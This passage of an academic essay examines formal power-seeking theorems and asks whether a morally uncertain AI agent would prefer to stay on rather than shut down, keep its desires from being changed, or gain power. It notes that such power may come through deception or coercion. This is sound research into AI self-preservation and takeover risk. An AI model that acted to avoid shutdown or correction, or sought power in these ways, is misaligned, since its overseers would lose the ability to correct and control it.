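In the fork, an agent that shuts down receives Off's reward for ever, but in Krakovna and Kramar's model it receives the reward only once. If an agent spreads its credence symmetrically over the compatible goals and will never learn which is right, every unseen state has the same expected reward, m. Shutting down then yields m, while carrying on yields a discounted total of m/(1 − γ), which is 10m when γ is 0.9. If m is positive, the agent carries on even though it has no use for open options. If m is negative, it shuts down. Krakovna and Kramar rule out the negative case by assuming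 that no reward is below zero. That is a substantial assumption for moral theories, since many of them count some outcomes as worse than nothing.

Turner has since come to regard optimal policies as a misleading frame for thinking about alignment, and thinks the original paper made a serious mistake in treating reward as what a trained agent pursues. He still considers the later results on retargetable decision-makers informative about systems that choose based on the consequences of their decisions. Krakovna and Kramar avoid part of the mistake, because their agent may learn a goal other than the training reward. But they still use the uniform draw, which amounts to assuming that training leaves an agent's values in unseen situations entirely to chance.

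Language models provide some evidence against that assumption. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a model criticises and rewrites answers to harmful requests according to written principles, and developers train a model on the results. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, used this method with four sets of principles. Three were based on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and the fourth on subordination to humans. They started with Mistral 7B, a small model that they had trained only to be helpful. More than 90% of its responses to safety tests were unsafe.

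Each training set had 1,000 examples, half of them about safety. For the "narrow" models, all the safety examples concerned either harassment or illegal acts. The researchers removed anything about weapons from the harassment examples and anything about misinformation from the illegal ones. The narrow models still became much safer in every category, including the removed one. Even the worst of them gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often than the original model.

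A model that learned to refuse harassment but whose values about weapons were random would not behave like this. Del Pinal and colleagues think that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them. If they are right, some of the goals compatible with a model's later training are much more likely than others. The comparison with Krakovna and Kramar is loose, because the original text surely covered weapons, and answering questions differs from planning ahead. But few real systems will face a situation completely unlike anything in their training.

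### What measurements of language models show

Del Pinal and colleagues also tested whether their models adopted the theory behind the training examples or just became better behaved. They gave each model 360 statements, divided equally among utilitarian ethics, deontology, virtue ethics and deference to authority, and asked whether it would say each one. Another model, Claude, classified the answers. Training on consequentialist examples made the model agree more with utilitarian statements and less with deontological ones, and deontological examples had the opposite effect.

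The researchers scored each model from 2 to 8. A model got the top score if it agreed with its own theory's statements more than with any other group of statements, and more than any other model did.

| Principles used in training | Broad safety examples | Narrow safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 8 | 8 |
| Consequentialism | 8 | 7 |
| Deontology | 6 | 8 |
| Subordination | 4 | 5 |

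The result for virtue ethics is weaker evidence because the original model already tended to agree with virtue ethics statements. For the other two theories, a few hundred training examples were enough to change which one a model endorsed. So a model's support for moral theories depends heavily on its training and can favour one theory from the start. But we can't infer credences from these scores, because they only record rankings and a model can endorse statements from several theories at once.

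Behaviour varies between commercial models too. According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, a news report from May 2026, Benedict Brady's Philosophy Bench tested models on 100 everyday dilemmas. In one, a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline. Three models judged by majority vote whether each response was closer to consequentialism or to deontology. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of requests that would break a deontological principle, while Grok 4.2 was the most consequentialist of the leading models. Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted most when instructed to follow one approach or the other. Across all model families, deontological instructions had a stronger effect than consequentialist ones.

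An earlier review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), found that models generally appeared consequentialist and inclined to avoid harm, which doesn't match the result for Claude. The review warns that such profiles may not reflect stable moral beliefs. In one experiment it describes, models' moral justifications changed to match the political identity mentioned in the prompt. If a model's apparent support for a theory changes with the wording of a request, the model has no single set of credences for the theorem to apply to.

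Telling a model which moral theory to follow doesn't settle what it will choose either. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) tested 14 models on 27 variants of the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley from one group of potential victims to another. The researchers ran each variant under ten framings, including a default and several moral theories. In a case involving five lobsters, models chose to intervene 41% of the time by default, 56% when told to be altruistic and 29% when told to be utilitarian. The utilitarian figure makes sense if the models doubted that lobsters can suffer much, even though intervening would save the greater number. We can't predict much about an agent's behaviour from its credence in utilitarianism unless we also know whose welfare it thinks counts, and for how much.

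Models also apply some theories better than others. *MoReBench* (2025) assigned models a theory and scored their reasoning within it. The models averaged 65.9 for Kantian deontology and 64.8 for Bentham's utilitarianism, but 58.0 for Aristotelian virtue ethics and 56.7 for David Gauthier's contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements between self-interested people. These scores measure how well models apply a theory, not how much they support it, but a model that gave Kant's and Aristotle's theories equal credence would probably misapply Aristotle's more often, so its choices would not reflect the two equally.

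No published study appears to have asked a model for its credences in rival moral theories and then checked whether its choices follow from them. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks a model, about the same dilemma, whether it is right to report someone, what people would actually do, and whether the model itself would report them. Researchers could adapt this design to compare a model's stated credences with its decisions.

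The most useful figure for applying the theorems would be a model's credence in theories on which it should let people switch it off. The closest available measure is Del Pinal and colleagues' test of deference to authority. The models trained on virtue ethics were the least willing to defer. The model trained broadly on subordination explicitly rejected only 5% of the statements in favour of deference, but it hedged so much that it seldom endorsed them either.

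## Taking a prize or waiting for a better one: how patient the agent must be

An agent that keeps its options open often has to wait longer for whatever it finally chooses. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow isolates the choice between acting and waiting in a game called Take or Wait. Each day the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's prize. An onlooker knows nothing about what the agent wants, so they have no reason to think it will like one prize more than another.

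If the game has n prizes and the agent's values for them are independent draws from the same distribution, the first prize is the best with probability 1/n. With five prizes, waiting on the first day is better under 80% of possible goals, provided that the agent loses nothing by the delay.

### Resolute and sophisticated choosers

Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should handle a series of choices. A resolute chooser picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it, even if a later step no longer looks best. A sophisticated chooser works backwards, predicting what its later self will do and taking that as given when deciding what to do now.

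Gallow separates the two with an agent that wants only paperclips. An infallible predictor has already given it 100 paperclips if it predicted that the agent would hand one back at the end, and nothing otherwise. Before that final choice, the agent can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction. Suppose it always chooses the act that would be the best news about how many paperclips it will have. Handing one back is good news while the agent doesn't know the prediction, because it means the agent was given the 100, but once the agent knows, handing one back only loses it a paperclip. A sophisticated chooser foresees this, gives up 90 to stay ignorant, hands one back and ends up with 9. A resolute chooser learns the prediction, hands one back anyway, as planned, and ends up with 99.

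Both kinds of chooser are more likely to wait in Take or Wait, but for different reasons. With five prizes, a resolute chooser has five plans, one for each prize. Each plan is equally likely to be the best, and four of them begin with waiting, so the chance of waiting is four in five. A sophisticated chooser compares today's prize with the best of the other four, since its later self would pick that one. Today's prize has an even chance of beating any one of the others, but only one chance in five of beating them all, so the chance of waiting is again four in five. The two chances match here because an agent whose values stay fixed has no reason to abandon its plan. Gallow warns that the size of the bias may differ in other games.

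The sophisticated chooser's argument assumes that the later self will know which prize is best. A morally uncertain agent can assume this only if it expects to learn which is best before it has to choose.

Gallow also shows that the bias is towards the possibility of further choices, even when the agent may not survive to make them. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option at once, and all the others start with roulette. So a resolute agent that is equally likely to favour any plan will probably play. Gallow thinks a sophisticated agent would probably play too, though it is more likely than the resolute one to choose safety.

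### The cost of delay

Gallow's game has no cost of delay, but we can add one by multiplying a prize's value by γ for each day the agent waits. If the values are uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that waiting is best on the first day of the five-prize game is

γ/2 + γ³/6 + γ⁶/12 + γ¹⁰/20.

| γ | Goals that favour waiting |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 0.99 | 78% |
| 0.9 | 63% |
| 0.75 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 27% |

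Most goals favour waiting only if γ is above about 0.79. Each term in the formula is the contribution of one later prize, and distant prizes contribute little when the agent is impatient. The fifth prize adds 5 percentage points when γ is 1, but only about 0.005 percentage points when γ is 0.5. The formula assumes that no prize is worse than nothing. If all the prizes were bad and the agent had to take one, discounting would give it a reason to wait.

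Delay also changes the woodland agent's decision. Selling today scores 0.6. If the agent waits for a signal that indicates the right theory with probability q, its expected score is q. If waiting multiplies that score by δ, waiting is better only when δq exceeds 0.6. When q is 0.8, δ must exceed 0.75. Even an agent certain to learn the truth should sell today if δ is below 0.6.

If the signal takes k years to arrive, δ is γᵏ. Waiting for a signal that is right 80% of the time is worthwhile for up to 28 years if the agent's γ is 0.99, but for only two years if it is 0.9.

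### Results that need a perfectly patient agent

Turner and colleagues' Propositions 6.6 and 6.9 hold at every discount rate. Their claim about shutdown comes from Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14, which hold only at γ = 1. Proposition 6.12, which compares the POWER of two states by the long-run patterns available from each, also holds only at γ = 1.

Take or Wait needs the results for γ = 1. Suppose each prize is a state in which the agent stays for ever. The later prizes all take more steps to reach than the first, so taking the first prize has no copy among the other options, just as shutdown has none in the eight-state fork. Only an agent that maximises average reward can ignore the extra steps.

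Real agents are unlikely to be that farsighted, but the results about POWER still hold, in a limited sense, when γ is slightly below 1. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER varies continuously with γ, up to and including γ = 1. So if an action leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 under some distribution, it also does so at every γ close enough to 1. How close depends on the distribution and the environment.

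The results about which action is optimal don't carry over so easily. Turner and colleagues prove that optimality probability approaches a limit as γ approaches 1, but they leave connecting this limit to their average-reward results to future work. In the fork, the two disagree when six of its eight states are good. Shutdown beats going right by 7 versions to 6 at every γ strictly between 0 and 1, but going right wins by 7 to 1 for an agent that maximises average reward. The difference comes from six versions in which R₀ is bad but the agent can reach a good state from it and stay there. One bad step doesn't affect the long-run average, so going right ties with shutdown, but any discounting breaks the tie in favour of shutdown.

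A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal at every discount rate γ close enough to 1. Such a policy also maximises average reward, but *Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes that the converse is false. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that every finite Markov decision process has a threshold below 1 above which any optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal. However, the threshold depends on the rewards, and no discount rate below 1 is high enough for every goal. If the first prize is worth 0.99 and the second is worth 1, waiting for the second is better only when γ is above 0.99, and if the first is worth 0.999, γ must be above 0.999.

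Ties have probability zero when rewards are independent draws from a continuous distribution, and the figures in the table approach 80% as γ approaches 1. But many moral theories count a wide range of outcomes as equally acceptable, which can easily produce ties. Suppose each of the five prizes has a 90% chance of being acceptable, worth 1, and is otherwise worth 0. At γ = 1, waiting is strictly better about 10% of the time, taking the first prize is strictly better about 0.01% of the time, and the rest are ties. At any lower γ, the result reverses, and taking the first prize is strictly better 90% of the time.

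### Theories with different discount rates

The theorems apply one discount rate to every reward function, but moral theories disagree about how much delay matters. On some theories, a benefit has the same value whenever it comes, while others allow us to favour the near future. (An agent that doesn't care about timing may still discount for risk. If it has a 1% chance each year of losing the opportunity for good, the effect is the same as setting γ to 0.99.)

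Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in a theory with a discount rate of 0.5 and credence 0.5 in a theory with a rate of 0.99. Suppose also that the theories share a scale, on which a reward today counts equally for both. If the agent maximises expected choiceworthiness, a reward t years away has the weight

½ × 0.5ᵗ + ½ × 0.99ᵗ.

Dividing each year's weight by the previous year's gives the effective discount factor for that year.

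| Year | Effective factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.745 |
| 2 | 0.826 |
| 3 | 0.890 |
| 5 | 0.960 |
| 10 | 0.989 |

So the agent is impatient about next year, but by the tenth year it is almost as patient as the more patient theory.

Economists found the same pattern in valuing the distant future under uncertainty. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, considers an investment that will pay off centuries from now, when the return on capital is unknown. Its expected value today depends on the average of the possible discount factors, not of the interest rates. The discount factors shrink fastest in scenarios with high interest rates, so those scenarios contribute less to the average the further away the payoff is, and the effective rate falls towards the lowest possible one. In the moral example, the factors 0.5 and 0.99 correspond to annual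 interest rates of 100% and about 1%. A reward ten years away would keep under 2% of its value at the average interest rate of about 50.5%, but it keeps 45% when we average the ten-year discount factors.

Weitzman's argument has influenced policy. In *Declining Discount Rates*, Cropper, Freeman and colleagues (2014) report that the UK and France already use such rates, and ask whether the US government should too.

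According to *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000), the effect depends on the uncertainty being persistent, meaning that a high rate now makes high rates later more likely. If a moral theory fixes the discount rate, that rate is as persistent as possible. But Weitzman's uncertainty is about the economy, and people in the future will be able to observe the return on capital, whereas a morally uncertain agent may never find out which discount rate is right.

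Even a small credence in a patient theory can have a large effect. Suppose the agent has credence 0.99 in the theory with a rate of 0.5 and 0.01 in the theory with a rate of 0.99. From the seventh year onwards, more than half the weight on each year's rewards comes from the patient theory. *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* finds that the expected harm from climate change in its model approaches infinity if we give even an infinitesimal probability to discounting future welfare by almost nothing each year.

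This gives the informal argument for power-seeking some support, since an agent with a little credence in a patient theory has reason to protect its distant options. But the size of the effect depends on how the theories are put on a common scale. So far, both theories have given the same weight to a reward today. If they instead give the same total weight to all of time, as POWER does through the factor 1 − γ in its formula, the patient theory has little weight in any single year. With even credences, the effective discount factor for the first year then falls from 0.745 to about 0.51.

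### Plans the agent will not keep

Mixing discount rates can also make an agent change its mind without learning anything. Suppose the agent with even credences can have a prize worth 0.8 this year or one worth 1 next year. It takes the 0.8, because the later prize is worth only 0.745 to it now. If the same two prizes are nine and ten years away, it prefers to wait for the larger one, because its effective discount factor for the tenth year is 0.989. But if it applies the same credences again nine years later, it will take the 0.8.

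So the agent plans to wait for a better prize but takes an early one whenever it is within reach. If the agent foresees this, it has a reason to act now to remove the early prize from its later choices, like the trustee who expected a developer to sway them. A mixture of discount rates can therefore give an agent a reason to close options.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes a procrastinator who values a day of play at 0.5, with a discount rate of 0.5, and a day of work at 0.3, with a discount rate of 0.9. For each plan, the procrastinator adds the discounted totals for work and play.

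| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. The next day the choice looks the same, so the procrastinator plays again and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

A resolute chooser would avoid this by sticking to the plan worth 3.20. A sophisticated chooser that works backwards from a known last day does no better than the procrastinator. Nothing it does today changes what it will do later, so each day it compares 0.5 for play with 0.3 for work, and plays. The two kinds of chooser behaved alike in Take or Wait, but when discount rates are mixed, the resolute chooser can end up with the best available plan and the sophisticated chooser with the worst.

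Pitis proves that this problem is general. Suppose an agent maximises expected value, is indifferent between two prospects whenever they are equally good by each of its objectives, and has the same preferences today about tomorrow's choices as it will have tomorrow. These requirements are inconsistent if its objectives can have different discount rates and each has some influence. The idea of the proof is that when two prospects are equally good by one objective, only the other affects the decision, so the agent must discount at the other's rate. By the same reasoning, it must also discount at the first objective's rate, which is impossible if the rates differ.

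Pitis solves this by letting the agent's rewards depend on its history, which takes one extra parameter for each objective. The agent with even credences then keeps to the weights it started with, so the impatient theory's weight halves every year. After nine years the impatient theory has about 0.2% of the total weight, although the agent still has credence 0.5 in it. The agent is now consistent over time, but its choices no longer reflect its credences. Pitis also proposes a compromise that gives up some consistency to be fairer to later generations.

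Converting all the theories to a single discount rate first would change the result for an agent that averages several theories, though not for an agent with only one. Turner and colleagues prove that for any reward function and any two discount rates strictly between 0 and 1, another reward function has the same optimal policies at the second rate as the original has at the first. But the conversion changes how much worse the other policies are, and the average depends on those differences. With Turner and colleagues' construction, going from a rate of 0.5 to 0.99 nearly doubles the loss from a single wrong step.

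Some comparisons hold even when the agent's moral theories have different discount rates. In the eight-state fork, every path on the left has a counterpart on the right that reaches the corresponding states at the same times, so the argument from exchanging left and right still works, as long as the exchange applies to all the theories at once. The comparison between survival and shutdown can depend on the discount rates, because an agent that stays on may take longer to reach a good state.

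### Urgent claims

A moral theory can favour acting now without discounting the future. On one such theory, a drowning person's claim to rescue comes before any long-term project, and someone who is drowning next year will have an equally strong claim then. If today's prize is a rescue, this theory favours taking it. Waiting would also permanently remove the option of rescue, since the person will be dead tomorrow.

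Suppose an agent playing the five-prize game has credence c in this theory, and its remaining credence is symmetric across the five prizes. If waiting loses nothing, the probability that taking today's prize is best is c + (1 − c)/5. When c exceeds 0.375, this probability is more than one half, so My Favourite Option recommends the rescue.

An agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness may need much less credence in the urgency theory to carry out the rescue. Suppose that the agent's credence in that theory is c, and that on it the rescue is worth u and the other prizes are worth nothing. On the agent's other theories, each prize's value is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1. Tomorrow the agent will learn which theory is right. Carrying out the rescue today is worth cu + 0.5(1 − c), and waiting is worth 0.8(1 − c). If c is 0.1, the agent should carry out the rescue if u is more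 than 2.7. If u can't exceed 1, the most that any prize can be worth on the other theories, the agent should carry out the rescue only if c is above about 0.23.

A theory that gives urgent claims absolute priority doesn't fit this calculation, because no finite u is large enough to represent it. If u is infinite, any nonzero credence in the theory makes the agent act at once, however patient its other theories would make it and however much it could learn by waiting.

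## Theories that judge the act as well as the outcome

A theory that puts rescue first judges an act by what happens to people. Many moral theories also judge how the agent brings about the result. Suppose an agent has promised a donor that it will ask her before changing anything on a plot of land. It can ring her, get her consent and build a clinic, or it can build the clinic without ringing. She would have agreed, and she will never find out that it didn't ask. The plot looks the same a year later either way.

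If a state describes only the plot, the two histories end in the same state. Turner and colleagues count such acts as equivalent because the acts lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. Any reward function on those states gives both acts the same value, but a theory that forbids breaking promises permits only the first.

### What rewards can express

One remedy is to let reward depend on the act as well as the state, as Ecoffet and Lehman do. Building without ringing can then carry a penalty. But in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that this isn't always enough. They consider rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. A task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories, and for each kind there are tasks that no such reward can express.

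In one of their examples, a robot on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. In another, an agent must choose each of two actions in exactly one of two states. The same difficulty affects a familiar moral rule, that we should treat like cases alike. Suppose an agent judges two applicants in turn, by a strict standard or a lenient one. Either standard will do if the agent uses it for both. Write a for the reward from the first decision and b for the reward from the second, after any discounting. The two fair policies have a combined value of

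[a(strict) + b(strict)] + [a(lenient) + b(lenient)].

The two unfair policies together have the same four terms as the two fair ones, so the two pairs have the same combined value. The fair policies therefore cannot both score higher than both unfair ones. This problem arises because, when the agent meets the second applicant, the state doesn't record how it treated the first.

Such tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Nearly every setting had some sets that no reward function could convey, and these became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. An efficient method can find a suitable reward function or establish that none exists. But even when a task can be conveyed in each of several environments, there may be no single reward function that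 works in all of them. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions for three other classes of task, including tasks with several objectives, which an agent with several moral theories faces.

### Writing the past into the state

The general remedy is to include a record of the past in the state. If the state for the second applicant includes the standard used for the first, a reward function can penalise using a different one. If each state contains the whole history so far, rewards on states can express any ranking of finite histories. But adding the record also changes the options that the power-seeking theorems compare.

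Suppose an agent can shut down now or look after a field for two years, sowing wheat or barley each year. If it shuts down, the field lies fallow. The table shows how many histories a theory distinguishes, assuming the theory gives each one a different value. Each history is then best in an equal share of the relabelled versions.

| What the theory looks at | Histories after shutdown | Histories after continuing | Versions that favour continuing |
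|---|---|---|---|
| The field in the final year | 1 | 2 | 2 in 3 |
| The field in both years | 1 | 4 | 4 in 5 |
| Which controls the agent operates, even if they are disconnected | 4 | 4 | 1 in 2 |

Over ten years, the share in the second row rises to 1,024 in 1,025, and the shares in the other two rows stay the same. So a record of what has happened in the world strengthens the tendency to continue, but a record of the agent's acts can remove it. In the last row, we can match each history that begins with shutdown to one that begins with continuing and swap their values, so neither choice has an advantage. Turner points out that the tendency disappears in this way when utility can depend on the full sequence of actions, the environment is deterministic and the agent always has the same number of actions available.

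For shutdown, the last row is implausible, because a moral theory would have to judge a disconnected machine by which controls it operates. If a machine that is off performs no acts, the count returns to 1 against 4. The last row is more relevant to a choice between two ways of staying on, since an agent with little power can perform as many acts as an agent with a lot. If moral theories could assign value to any pattern of acts, more power wouldn't make an option more likely to be right. But actual theories are more regular, so one that forbids lying on Mondays generally forbids it on Tuesdays too.

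Recording how the agent acted can also reverse a result. In the eight-state fork with independent uniform rewards, an agent that maximises average reward does better on the right than on the left 60% of the time. Suppose the agent can enter the left side with or without the owner's permission, and every later state on the left records which. The agent can then settle in either of two versions of L₁, and these can stand in for R₁ and R₂. Theorem 6.13 now implies that most reward functions favour the left. The right does better only 45% of the time.

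The reversal happens because the calculation counts trespassing as a new candidate for the best outcome. If all the agent's theories rank trespassing no higher than entering with permission, the extra route adds nothing and the figure returns to 60%. So including a record of the past can make the theorems' count less informative about a moral agent, unless we also specify how the agent's theories rank what the record contains.

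### Small worlds and grand worlds

Gallow draws a related distinction between small-world and grand-world decisions. A world is one way things might turn out, described in as much detail as the decision problem includes. A decision is small-world if at least one world could result from two different acts. It is grand-world if every world includes enough detail to settle which act the agent chose, so that no two acts can lead to the same world. The clinic case is small-world if the worlds describe only the plot, and grand-world if they include the phone call.

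Whether a decision is small-world or grand-world affects which acts can be best. Suppose an agent can bring about any world it chooses with certainty, or take one act that might bring about any of them. In a small-world decision, the uncertain act can never be better than all the others, because the agent could pick its favourite world. In a grand-world decision it can be, if the agent prefers not to know what the future holds. Someone who thinks it fairest to toss a coin for the last dose of a medicine has such a preference. More generally, Gallow proves that for any act in a grand-world decision, infinitely many possible desires make that act better than every alternative.

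Gallow notes that Turner and colleagues assume small worlds, but prefers grand ones because real agents face them. For instance, an agent that wants to calculate the digits of π might prefer not to take time from its calculations to seize resources.

Gallow then asks what an onlooker should expect if the agent's desires are a random sample from all possible desires. The onlooker expects every world to satisfy the agent equally well on average, and thinks a world is as likely to exceed that average by any given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount. How well each world satisfies the agent must also be independent, so that learning about one world reveals nothing about the others. A further technical condition rules out ties. Unlike exchangeability, these conditions require independence and let the agent care much more about some worlds than about others.

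According to Gallow's Proposition 3, in a one-off decision between any two acts with different expected consequences, such desires are equally likely to favour either act. The difference in the acts' expected utility is a weighted sum of the worlds' values, measured from their common average. The terms are independent and each is distributed symmetrically around zero, so the sum is too. This also holds for small worlds. Someone comparing shutting down with one other fixed plan therefore has no reason to expect the agent to prefer either.

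With three or more acts, they need not all be equally likely to be best. Proposition 4 adds the assumption that the worlds' values are independent draws from a single normal distribution. In a grand-world decision, an act is then more likely to be best the less it leaves to chance. Gallow measures this by

‖P‖ = √(p₁² + p₂² + …),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the worlds the act might lead to. An act with a certain result scores 1, and one that amounts to a coin toss between two worlds scores about 0.71. An act that spreads its probability over many worlds averages their values, so its expected utility is rarely very high or very low. In Gallow's illustration, three acts that leave different amounts to chance have probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29% of being best. The act that leaves least to chance is also the most likely to be worst.

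By Proposition 5, each act in a grand-world decision with n acts has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being best, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. An act's probability is close to this minimum when the act leaves so much to chance that its expected utility is always near the average. If there are two other acts and both have certain results, this act is best only when both results are below average, which happens about one time in four.

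If a morally uncertain agent's own credences satisfy the conditions, these figures are its credences that each act is right. An agent that follows My Favourite Option will lean towards acts with predictable results. Gallow doubts that this favours the usual forms of power-seeking, because an agent can't easily predict what it will choose after improving its own intelligence, and if it is a novel and disruptive presence, staying on may make outcomes less predictable than shutting down would.

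An agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness and can't learn is indifferent between all policies, even if its theories judge acts as well as outcomes, because every world has the same expected value.

### More choices without more safety

The bias towards further choices that Gallow describes also holds in grand worlds. Suppose an agent can keep its present desires and then choose between two prizes, a and b, or let someone change its desires so that it will choose a. Each world includes both the prize and whether the desires changed, so the agent may care about either. Changing its desires leads to one world for certain, while keeping them lets the agent choose the better of two. Gallow concludes that the agent is more than 50% likely to keep its desires. If the worlds' values are independent draws from the same distribution, the probability is two-thirds.

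But a choice can leave an agent with more options and still be dangerous, as in Gallow's Russian roulette game. Suppose the game lasts at most two rounds, each with a one-in-six chance of death. The agent has three plans: take the safe option at once, play once and then take it, or play twice. These plans can lead to five worlds: the agent takes the safe option at once, dies in the first round, survives it and stops, dies in the second round, or survives both.

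If the values of the five worlds are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the safe option is best at the outset for only 36% of possible desires. Playing is best for the other 64%, although no agent that plays has better than a five-in-six chance of surviving, so an agent that wanted only to survive would take the safe option. If all three plans were equally likely to be best, as Gallow assumes for a resolute chooser, playing would be best for 67%. The figure is slightly lower here because the outcome of playing depends more on chance.

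Under these desires, dying is on average no worse than any other outcome. That isn't true for an agent whose theories agree that its destruction would be a loss. The bias towards further choices also doesn't clearly favour removing humans. Gallow points out that other agents who deliberate tend to force an agent to make more decisions, so a future without people might offer it fewer choices.

### How much one wrong act counts

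Act-based judgements are hard to reconcile with the results for patient agents. Suppose going right in the fork means breaking a promise. The agent has credence 0.1 in a theory on which breaking it is wrong by w units and nothing else matters. On its other theories, only states matter, and their rewards are independent and uniformly distributed. The agent maximises expected choiceworthiness, and whichever way it goes, it will learn on arrival which theory is right.

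At γ = 0.9, the extra options on the right are worth about 0.64 units under the theories that evaluate states. Going right is better than going left only if 0.9 × 0.64 exceeds 0.1w, so w must be below about 5.8. At γ = 0.99, the extra options are worth about 8.1 units, and w can be as high as 73. The agent breaks the promise only once but benefits from the options at every later step, so a more patient agent gives the promise less weight relative to the benefits.

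An agent that maximises average reward ignores the broken promise, however large the finite value of w. The claim about shutdown rests on Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14, which concern this kind of agent. Applying them to theories that judge acts means assuming that a single wrong, however serious, is negligible beside an unlimited future, which few people who believe in moral prohibitions would accept.

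We could avoid this by recording the broken promise in every later state and lowering each state's reward. At a credence of 0.1, a reduction of 0.75 per step cancels the advantage of going right for an agent that maximises average reward. But this treats the wrong as continuing for ever, which isn't how most people think of a broken promise. The calculation also can't represent an absolute prohibition, just as it can't represent an absolutely urgent claim.

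### Aversion to power and attraction to it

Tarsney considers agents with "non-consequentialist" preferences about their own actions. Such an agent might dislike seeking power so much that it refrains even when power would lead to better outcomes. If aversions can be arbitrarily strong, we can't be certain that an agent will take any particular option. But Tarsney suggests that an agent with unknown goals may still be at least as likely to choose more power as less. Someone who knows nothing about the agent's basic preferences has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it. Tarsney leaves the full question to future work.

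A short argument supports the suggestion for a direct comparison of left and right in the fork. The argument appears to be unpublished, but it relies only on the exchange of sides used earlier.

1. Judge outcomes alone for now. Let D be the value of the best plan on the right minus the value of the best plan on the left. Let C be the value of the best right-hand copy of a left-hand plan, minus the value of the best plan on the left. D is never less than C, because the right also offers plans that aren't copies.
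2. Exchanging the two sides turns C into −C. If the exchange leaves the credences unchanged, C is as likely to be positive as negative, by the same amounts.
3. Now add b, a theory's judgement of the act of going right. If b is independent of the outcomes' values and is as likely to be positive as negative, by the same amounts, C + b has the same symmetry as C.
4. D + b is never less than C + b, so it is positive at least as often as it is negative.

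Going right is therefore at least as likely to be better than going left, however strong the judgements of the act are.

Step 3 seems wrong for moral theories, though it is reasonable for an ignorant onlooker. Agents often gain power by deceiving people, coercing them or taking their property. Many theories forbid these acts even when the results are good, and hardly any count them as good in themselves. Many theories also judge acts more harshly than omissions. Letting people switch a machine off is usually an omission, while stopping them takes an act, often a deceptive or forceful one.

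A fairly small credence in such prohibitions can reverse the comparison. Suppose right does better than left with probability 0.6 on the agent's other theories, and the agent has credence a in theories that forbid going right. Right is then more likely to be the better choice only if 0.6(1 − a) exceeds 0.5, so a must be below about 17%. If a is higher and these are the only two options, an agent that follows My Favourite Option goes left.

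However, some moral rules about acts count against leaving or shutting down. A guardian has a duty not to abandon a child, and a machine that has promised to keep a hospital's ventilators running would break that promise by shutting down.

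## New options that cost nothing: a result that needs no symmetry

Going left and going right in the fork lead to separate sets of futures, so comparing them in the theorems requires relabelling one set. If an agent can keep every option it already has and gain new ones, the comparison needs no relabelling. Tarsney also covers this case, and the results apply to a morally uncertain agent with far fewer assumptions.

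### Positions as sets of lotteries

In Tarsney's decision trees, an agent follows a path to one of a finite number of final outcomes, of which there are at least three. At some points the agent chooses the next branch, and at others the branch is random, with fixed probabilities. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every point where it has a choice, which may include choosing at random. Each strategy yields a lottery, a list of the final outcomes with their probabilities. Tarsney treats power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about from its current point in the tree.

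We can draw lotteries over three outcomes as points in a triangle. Each corner gives one outcome for certain, and each point inside gives every outcome some chance. Suppose a council owns the plot of woodland and will draw lots between the small clinic, the hospital and protecting the wood. An agent with no influence has only one lottery available, the centre of the triangle. With a seat on the council, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 0.4, leaving 0.3 for each of the others. These three lotteries form a smaller triangle around the centre, and the agent can reach any point inside it by randomising among them.

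Tarsney asks which kinds of power a random agent would choose. The agent's utilities come from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no pattern of utilities, and gives zero probability to complete indifference. A kind of power is weakly convergent if, for every such distribution, the agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more of it as the position with less. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the position with more, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses that position with probability 1. Tarsney's first four propositions apply these standards to four kinds of power.

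| Relation | The new position has more power if | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | it offers all the old lotteries and at least one more | Strict, not absolute |
| Interiority | every old lottery lies inside the new set, with room on all sides | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds once we relabel the outcomes of the old lotteries | Weak only |
| Permuted interiority | interiority holds once we relabel the outcomes of the old lotteries | Strict, not absolute |

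A utility function divides the triangle into parallel lines of equal expected utility, and the agent wants to reach the best line it can. For Proposition 1, the old region lies inside the new one, so the new region reaches a line at least as good. The new region also contains a point outside the old one. Since the old region is convex, we can draw a straight line with that point on one side and the whole old region on the other. A utility function whose lines are parallel to this one, and which increases towards the new point, strictly favours the new position. So do all utility functions close enough to it, and together they have a positive probability. The remaining utility functions either favour the new position too or are indifferent, in which case the agent chooses at random. The agent therefore chooses the new position with a probability of more than half.

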